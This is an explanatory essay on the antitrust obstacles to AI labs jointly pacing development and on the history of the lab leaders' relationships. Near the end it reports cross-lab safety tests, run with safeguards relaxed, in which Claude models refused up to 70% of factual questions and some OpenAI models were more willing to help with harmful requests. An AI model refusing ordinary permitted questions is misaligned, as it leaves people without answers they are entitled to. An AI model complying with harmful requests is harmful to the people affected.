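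The lysine cartel of the 1990s shows how far such monitoring can go. Five makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on how much each would sell. They reported their sales every month, and a company that sold too much in a year was supposed to compensate by buying from one that had sold too little. One executive was secretly recording the meetings for the FBI, so the others' personal relationships with him were much less safe than they assumed.

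Friendly contact has worked less well without good monitoring. In the 1950s, managers from General Electric, Westinghouse and smaller companies met in hotels and on golf trips to fix the prices of heavy electrical equipment. They knew each other well, but they kept breaking their agreements by cutting prices. In the winter of 1954–55, some buyers got discounts of nearly half. Seven of the executives went to jail in 1961.

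Talking does seem to help settle disputes before they become price wars. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the records of the Sugar Institute, through which American refiners coordinated from 1927 to 1936. When one refiner suspected another of cheating, they usually discussed the accusation first, and many cases turned out to be misunderstandings. Retaliation was rare and mild. In a laboratory experiment, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) let some groups of two to eight players, acting as competing firms, write to each other. Communication raised profits in groups of every size and raised them most in medium-sized groups, and the players kept cooperating after the experimenters cut it off.

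A friendship between executives could serve the same purpose as those messages, but it doesn't give them a way to verify a rival's sales or to restrain a competitor who was never invited to take part.

### When restraint helps the public

A price cartel and an agreement to pace AI development need much the same things. Each member has to give up an advantage, trust that the others are doing so, and hope that no outsider takes the business. But buyers pay less when a cartel fails, whereas rivals who fail to restrain themselves in a dangerous race may hurt people who never bought anything from them.

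A single agreement can also serve both safety and profit. If the labs all trained new models more slowly, they would save money, and the leaders would face less competition from each other's next release. An outsider who sees them slow down together can't tell from that alone whether they fear an accident or want higher profits.

Carmakers have given regulators reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American manufacturers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies denied it, but accepted a court order that barred such conduct. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust, and had agreed not to compete to clean it better than the law required.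 Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. In both cases, competitors with a legitimate reason to meet allegedly used the meetings to slow down a technology that protected the public, rather than to fix car prices.

### What counts as an agreement?

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has prohibited every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a product does not violate it, even if its competitors then do the same. People who join an illegal agreement can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

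The agreement does not have to be written down or even spoken. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew what the others were being asked to do. Most of them complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that it was enough for a conspiracy that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. The government did not have to prove that they had talked to each other.

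An invitation to fix prices is not an agreement if the rival refuses it. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, phoned Howard Putnam, the head of Braniff, and told him to raise his fares by 20%, promising to raise his own the next morning. Putnam had taped the call and gave the recording to the government. Because he had refused, the Justice Department had to sue for attempted monopolisation rather than price-fixing.

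Parallel conduct falls between these two cases and is what courts see most often. Companies in the same market face the same costs and read the same news, so they often act alike without any agreement between them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel conduct, such as facts that suggest a prior agreement, before they can demand the companies' internal documents.

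Friendship between executives is weak evidence of conspiracy under these rules because it shows only that they had an opportunity to conspire, as would attending the same trade conference. Friendship can still increase the legal risk to conspirators. The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied the electrical equipment conspiracies and found that participants with more direct contacts were more likely to be found guilty, because more people could testify against them.

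### Is safety a defence?

Once there is an agreement, its legality depends on how a court analyses it. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, or automatically, so the companies may not argue that their agreement was reasonable or did good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

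Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to pause could easily fall into the first group. In form, it is a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and the Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits on output without further inquiry. But in the case Felstead quotes for this, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televising college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The labs could similarly argue that nobody can supply safe advanced AI if all the developers are racing. A court might find this unconvincing, since any lab could sell a safer product alone.

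The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Under that ruling, a defendant may cite benefits to competition, such as better or cheaper products, but may not argue that competition itself is too dangerous for its industry.

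This is the biggest legal problem for pacing, because its advocates argue precisely that competition has made AI development too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the risk were catastrophic and fell mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. That is possible, but no precedent guarantees it, and a company's lawyers would have to advise it to accept years of litigation to find out.

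Safety standards are easier to defend in court. Judges usually assess them under the rule of reason, because buyers benefit from knowing that a product meets a common test. But companies have abused them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, claiming that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving it at the annual meeting. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

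### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Competing labs could cooperate on much besides the pace of development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Felstead, lists joint model testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared methods and computing power, and common technical standards. Labs already do some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to share safety information. Most of these activities would not reduce what the labs produce, but they could become unlawful if the participants also shared their prices or launch dates.

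A pause is the hardest case. Felstead bases his analysis on *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models until someone had investigated and dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on what makes the other labs stop.

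| Why the other labs stop | What they have promised each other | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Nothing | Low |
| An auditor tells them to, under separate contracts with each lab | Nothing directly, but one lab's failure still halts the others | Moderate |
| They have a formal agreement | To stop developing certain models | High, possibly automatic illegality |
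| A statute orders them to | Nothing | Very low |

The auditor doesn't remove the risk, because a judge may see the separate contracts as one arrangement, much as the justices did with the eight distributors in 1939. Felstead points out that the features most likely to make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and a penalty for defecting) would also prove that an agreement existed and show its terms.

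If executives who know each other well left everything informal, they would lose the verification and still face much of the legal risk, because Section 1 also covers unwritten understandings. Gary's dinners involved no contract or penalties, but the government still treated them as price control.

### What could the government permit?

Guidance is the weakest of several ways the government could reduce the danger. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge its plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. The agencies can withdraw either one quickly, and neither stops customers or state governments from suing. The two agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in 2024. According to Felstead, the agencies have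 since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

Congress has passed some laws that make it legally safer for competitors to cooperate. A 1984 law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and, if the ventures register, limits damages to the actual loss. But it excludes most agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so it would help a shared testing laboratory more than an agreement to pause work. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic under official supervision.

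The most complete protection would be a statute requiring labs to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies are not conspiring when they obey the same law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Personal ties would also matter much less, because no lab would have to rely on another's goodwill. An American waiver or statute would not settle the legal question abroad, as the European fines on carmakers suggest.

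The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a group of antitrust lawyers whether companies that slow down together for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed even letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because officials might then excuse restraints of trade for any fashionable social goal. A third thought the labs should be regulated in advance rather than left to agree among themselves.

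Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that antitrust law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver implies. This is probably right for testing and accident reporting, but much less clear for an agreement to limit how fast capabilities grow.

### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged the problem when he proposed a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by admitting outside evaluators. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei said some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between labs, and to issue "a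 narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been holding talks before Amodei published his essay. Amodei and Altman may have meant different kinds of coordination. Companies can probably discuss a body that sets standards without a waiver, but they might need one to agree on a joint limit on progress.

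The industry seems to have asked in private for a broader exemption than Amodei described. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Unlike a waiver for conversations, which would protect the exchange of information, this exemption would protect the slowdown itself.

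The administration's term "moat-digging" means that the leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, since they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit AI development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big business agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

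Asking for both is less contradictory than Ferguson suggests, because a company that fears losing a race might accept either a binding law or a binding agreement. But officials can't easily tell such a company from one that wants protection from competition. The labs' leaders may know each other well enough to judge each other's motives, but regulators and customers don't know them that well and have reason to be more suspicious when executives are close.

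### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

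The plaintiffs treat the speed of improvement as a kind of output. They argue that subscribers pay partly for the better models they expect to receive, so an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms them, just as an agreement to make less steel harms people who buy steel. They do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are false. They oppose collective restraint without an exemption, but they do not object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to the companies asking for an exemption (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

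Their evidence of an agreement is almost entirely public. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They read Amodei's essay as an offer, and the approving replies that day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, that described intense pressure not to slow down alone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, later confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

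The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. If a court accepts this reasoning, it will punish executives for being candid about the law. Future rivals would learn to say nothing in public, which would make their intentions harder for others to check.

The companies' best defence is probably that no agreement existed. An executive can praise a rival's idea without promising to carry it out. Amodei's essay described coordination as something companies still had to arrange, partly with government help, and he committed only Anthropic. The public replies set no speed limit, date or threshold. In *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, the distributors received a specific demand and then changed their contracts to meet it.

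The weeks of private talks are more useful to the plaintiffs than the public statements, because outsiders don't know what the participants agreed to. The talks were probably lawful if they were about tests and standards, but the plaintiffs have a much stronger case if the participants discussed when to train or release models. Reports of the talks name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Musk's SpaceXAI, so the case against that company looks weaker.

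The companies can also say that nobody has lost anything yet. To win damages, subscribers would have to show that the agreement delayed their access to a better model, which is hard to do six days after the alleged offer. This defence is weaker against an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss. Another defence is that the companies were trying to influence the government. Competitors do not violate antitrust law by jointly asking Congress or an agency to act, even when they want to limit competition, although a judge may admit what they said as evidence of their purpose. This defence would protect the request for a waiver better than it would protect any talks the labs held without one.

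News coverage has so far reported the filing but no ruling. If the companies ask for the case to be dismissed, the judge will have to decide whether the public statements and private talks together make an agreement plausible under *Twombly*. A decision for the plaintiffs would not mean that the labs had broken the law, but it would let the plaintiffs' lawyers demand the executives' messages to one another. Even before then, company lawyers have good reason to tell executives who are old friends to stop discussing the pace of development without a lawyer present. That would take away much of what the friendships could contribute, because the frank private conversations that friendship allows are the ones antitrust lawyers fear most.

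## How are the leaders of the frontier AI labs connected?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had been colleagues, business partners or rivals for about a decade before subscribers sued their companies over an alleged pact. Most of their ties come from past work together, and several of them concluded from that experience that the others could not be trusted.

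| Pair | How they are connected | Relations by the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and Hassabis | Met in 2012, and Musk invested in DeepMind | Rivals since 2015 |
| Musk and Altman | Founded OpenAI with others in 2015 | Musk had sued Altman and lost |
| Altman and Amodei | Worked together at OpenAI, 2016–2020 | Openly hostile |
| Musk and Amodei | Main funder and researcher at OpenAI, 2016–2018 | Competitors |
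| Hassabis and Amodei | Google, which owns DeepMind, is a large investor in Anthropic | Competitors, but cordial in public |
| Altman and Hassabis | No shared workplace | Competitors |

### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He met Musk in 2012 through the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund had backed both DeepMind and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Hassabis warns Musk that a colony on Mars would not protect people if dangerous AI followed them there. Musk then invested in DeepMind and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make money.

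When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to put together a rival offer and urged Hassabis not to sell. Musk had argued about the dangers of AI with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and thought Page took them too lightly. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, in January 2014. In 2015 Musk hosted a meeting at SpaceX of advisers on the ethics of DeepMind's work, and was unimpressed.

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders feared that a single person or profit-seeking company could control advanced AI, and Musk gave the lab $38 million over several years. By Musk's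 account, Page ended their friendship after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google.

Musk learned from Hassabis how capable DeepMind was years before most people had heard of it. He couldn't change who owned the company, so he funded a competitor. This resembles the models described earlier, in which learning a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous. But Altman was already worried about Google, and Google's researchers published much of their work, so a second lab might have appeared even if Musk and Hassabis had never met.

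The founders soon became suspicious of each other too. By 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money, but Musk wanted control of it. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They added that the structure Musk proposed would allow him to become a dictator himself. The other founders refused to give Musk control, and he left the board in 2018.

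### The group house on Delano Avenue

The ties between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic go back to a shared house in San Francisco, according to Keach Hagey's March 2026 account in the *Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished. Amodei, then a researcher at Google, lived there in 2016 with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and often visited. He had already tried to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team, and Amodei joined in mid-2016. Daniela followed later. In 2017 Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The foundation disclosed that he lived with Amodei and was engaged to Daniela.

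The leaders quarreled repeatedly despite these close relationships. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on coordination. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could bring the AI companies together, then connect them with the US government, and eventually help create an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. He named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council as buyers, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei considered selling it to Russia or China close to treason and thought about resigning.

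In *The Atlantic* on 29 September 2026, the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the AI labs, also traced the split to this "Countries Plan". *A Split That Changed the AI Landscape* (Long, 2026), a Chinese summary of Roose's article, reports that five people described a proposed auction of rights to OpenAI's future technology. Amodei objected by email that December that the auction would make an arms race worse. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Whichever account is right, a proposal for rival labs to coordinate became a reason for their future leaders to distrust each other.

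### Promises that people remember differently

After Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei agreed to stay only if those two would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did a bad job. Altman could have kept both promises, but Amodei felt that the second undermined the first.

A more important dispute concerned OpenAI's 2018 charter. In it, the lab promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. This was a rare written promise of restraint by a frontier AI lab, although OpenAI alone would judge when it applied. When Microsoft was negotiating a $1 billion investment in 2019, Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block OpenAI from keeping this promise.

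Microsoft's contract did not include the guarantee, and Amodei concluded that Altman had misled him about the negotiations. According to *The Inside Story of Altman and Dario's Falling-Out* (ifeng, 2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, Altman says he does not remember the dispute. Amodei also discovered that the list of customers approved to test the GPT-3 language model was longer than the one Altman had sent him. In early 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of getting colleagues to complain about him to the board, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having named her.

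Amodei was not easy to work with either. Colleagues told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally necessary on safety grounds, which made anyone who disagreed seem careless. He and his allies set up private Slack channels and used jargon that other staff couldn't follow. To Vima reports that he also resented how little credit he got. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

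### "The Divorce"

By 2019 Amodei was considering a move to DeepMind. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that they start a company with others who cared most about safety. Before leaving, Amodei asked OpenAI to give his safety team the power to stop any product launch, though he mostly expected it to refuse. In Hagey's account in To Vima, he also insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. The future founders discussed their plans in a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school acronym for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

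When OpenAI refused, both sides hired or consulted lawyers and settled the terms of what the leavers called "The Divorce". According to Long, the leavers had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, after which they could not recruit any for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and each side promised not to disparage the other in public. In December 2020, Amodei and six others announced their departure at a company-wide video meeting. Jack Clark, the head of policy, typed "I love you all" into the chat, and moments later OpenAI cut off their accounts and locked their laptops.

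These terms were the first agreement between the two groups that became rival labs, and they relied very little on trust. They set time limits and dealt mostly with conduct that either side could observe. People who had come to distrust each other could still negotiate an exit, because both sides wanted a clean break and neither needed to know the other's plans.

Roose's and Hagey's sources mostly took sides, and they were recalling events several years later. Emails support parts of the story, such as Amodei's objection to the Countries Plan. But there may never be a reliable record of what Altman told Amodei about Microsoft.

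In both accounts, safety, power and personal grievances all contributed to the split. A disagreement about safety alone might have led Amodei to DeepMind. Instead he founded a competitor, Anthropic, which he originally expected to keep to about 50 people. Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the close on 19 November 2026, the day it listed its shares, according to *Silicon Valley's Most Expensive Breakup* (TMTPost, 2026).

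### Shared investors, teachers and staff

The labs have several investors in common. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic by early 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early backer, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Investors who own part of two rival companies gain less when one takes customers from the other, so they might prefer less competition. But there is little sign that shared investors have persuaded the labs to restrain themselves. OpenAI has also tried to limit the overlap. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the company had asked its investors not to fund several rivals, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

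Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also connects several of the leaders. He supervised Sutskever's doctorate in Toronto, and had earlier founded the London research unit where Hassabis and Legg met. These connections help explain how the leaders came to share ideas about AGI, but Hinton's students did not all take the same side. In 2024, after winning a Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman. Altman also has a personal tie to Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's new AI lab in 2025. The two reportedly lived together for a time during the pandemic.

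Staff often move between the labs. Jan Leike worked on safety at DeepMind and then OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also joined Anthropic that year but left within months. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, both left OpenAI to start their own labs.

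Someone who joins a lab from a rival can tell her new colleagues which of the rival's leaders keep their word and how seriously they take a danger. She can also give away trade secrets. In 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through a departing xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). OpenAI then asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

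### Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

In his main case, filed in 2024, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded when they turned it into a business. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft could also have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm when he hoped to control it, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of xAI.

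After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had broken a promise to Musk. The jurors also did not consider OpenAI's claim that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

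Musk had a second dispute with OpenAI, over its partnership with Apple. His companies sued both in 2025, alleging that building ChatGPT into the iPhone kept rival chatbots out of the market. In mid-September 2026, within days of endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown, Musk asked the court to drop Apple from the case but not OpenAI (AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit*). The judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms of the settlement between Apple and Musk's company, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

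The lawsuits have also made it riskier for lab leaders to be frank. Lawyers obtained years of emails between the founders and questioned the founders under oath, and many of the emails and much of the testimony became public.

### How much of the rivalry is personal?

*Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a June Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the tension between Altman and Amodei as the driving force of the AI boom. Its most striking example is the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early in 2022 but did not release it, and later said it had wanted to do safety research first. OpenAI was considering a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant of its own. When rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022, he ordered his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

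Anthropic held back alone, and a rumour about what it had built may have brought OpenAI's launch forward by about four months. If Altman had trusted Amodei enough to ask, he might have learned that Anthropic was in no hurry. But Anthropic could have changed its plans at any time, and a company that expects to profit from being first would worry about a competitor whether it was run by a stranger or a former colleague.

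The companies also had commercial reasons to compete over their stock market listings. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. The first to list could expect an advantage in buying chips, building data centres and hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told investors that Anthropic overstated its revenue, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including what it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers to stop leaks.

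Altman and Google's Hassabis have no such feud, yet Google declared an internal emergency after ChatGPT appeared, rushed out its own chatbot, and merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023. Hassabis and Amodei get on well enough to share a stage, but their companies still compete for the same customers and researchers. Market competition would probably have led these companies to race whatever their leaders thought of each other.

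Grievance better explains conduct that brings little commercial benefit. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the technology executives on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, would not take each other's hands and touched elbows instead. In internal messages Amodei has called Altman and OpenAI "evil", and he compared Altman's legal battle with Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and fond of displaying their virtue.

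Personal hostility can sometimes also help a company commercially. Anthropic's staff talk of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative", and its Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, though they did not name OpenAI. Altman called the advertisements deceptive. Weeks later the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use AI, and Altman announced OpenAI's own deal for classified work, which he said included similar limits. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote that he had often seen such behaviour from Altman.

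Amodei's reaction combined dislike with distrust. In the assurance game described earlier, dislike means that a leader needs more confidence in her rival's restraint before she will slow down, while distrust lowers the confidence she has. If Amodei's memories are accurate, his distrust is useful because it may stop him from relying on a promise that Altman would break. If they are inaccurate, his distrust could prevent an agreement that both would have kept.

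### Who proposed a merger in November 2023?

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next few days, directors talked to Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. They could imagine him running OpenAI because he had led its research for years.

It is unclear who made the first approach. Sutskever, who was on the board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea, as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He linked the contact to another director, Helen Toner. Marketing AI Institute quotes her reply that she "wasn't the one" who arranged the call. She also disputed his recollection that the other directors had favoured a merger. Sutskever said the talks ended because of practical obstacles. These probably included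 the companies' agreements with their investors.

The directors could not have delivered a merger with Anthropic. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days. Daily Sabah reported that news of the approach infuriated many of them. At Anthropic, a communications executive asked Amodei to delete his message calling OpenAI evil in case it leaked. The proposed merger somewhat resembled the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. But it came during a fight over Altman's job, which made it look like a takeover by people who had left OpenAI three years earlier.

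### The Frontier Model Forum

That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a more durable connection, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety research and common practices for testing advanced models. The four companies announced it jointly, but the US government had given them a strong push. Five days earlier, at the White House, seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments that included creating or joining such a forum.

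The Frontier Model Forum doesn't depend on its members' leaders liking each other. It has its own staff, and it kept working through Altman's dismissal and the quarrels that followed. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, although their leaders had no part in OpenAI's history. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing under an agreement is more reliable than hoping a researcher will warn a former colleague. But members can leave, the forum can't make them slow down, and Musk's xAI was not among its founders.

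### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. The companies presented this as a joint decision and did not say who had suggested it. Wojciech Zaremba, who spoke publicly about it for OpenAI, had co-founded the lab and worked there with Anthropic's founders until they left. Ties like these may have made the arrangement easier to propose, but the two chief executives were on bad terms when their researchers carried it out.

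OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of its tests. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company could run the tests itself instead of relying on the other's word. But the models were already on the market, so neither company learned what the other was building next or how fast.

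Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude at about the same time, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to develop competing products. Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, and Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety evaluations.

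## What happened when AI lab leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow down, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed it. They agreed in public even though four months earlier Musk had been asking a court to remove Altman from OpenAI, and in February Altman and Amodei had refused to hold hands on stage. How much the agreement mattered depends on what their companies did in the following three months.

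### Three plans and a petition

The leaders' public positions had been getting closer since the early summer. Over five weeks ending in mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the three plans. All three leaders wanted independent outsiders to test these models before release, and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

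None of this required the three men to trust each other, because each plan was a request to the government. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed that July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It did not ask the employees' own companies to slow down, and it said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone.

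The signatories came from competing companies. Of the 20 people listed first, eight worked at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at the start-up Thinking Machines. At least seven of the 20, including Amodei, had once worked at OpenAI and now worked for a competitor. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

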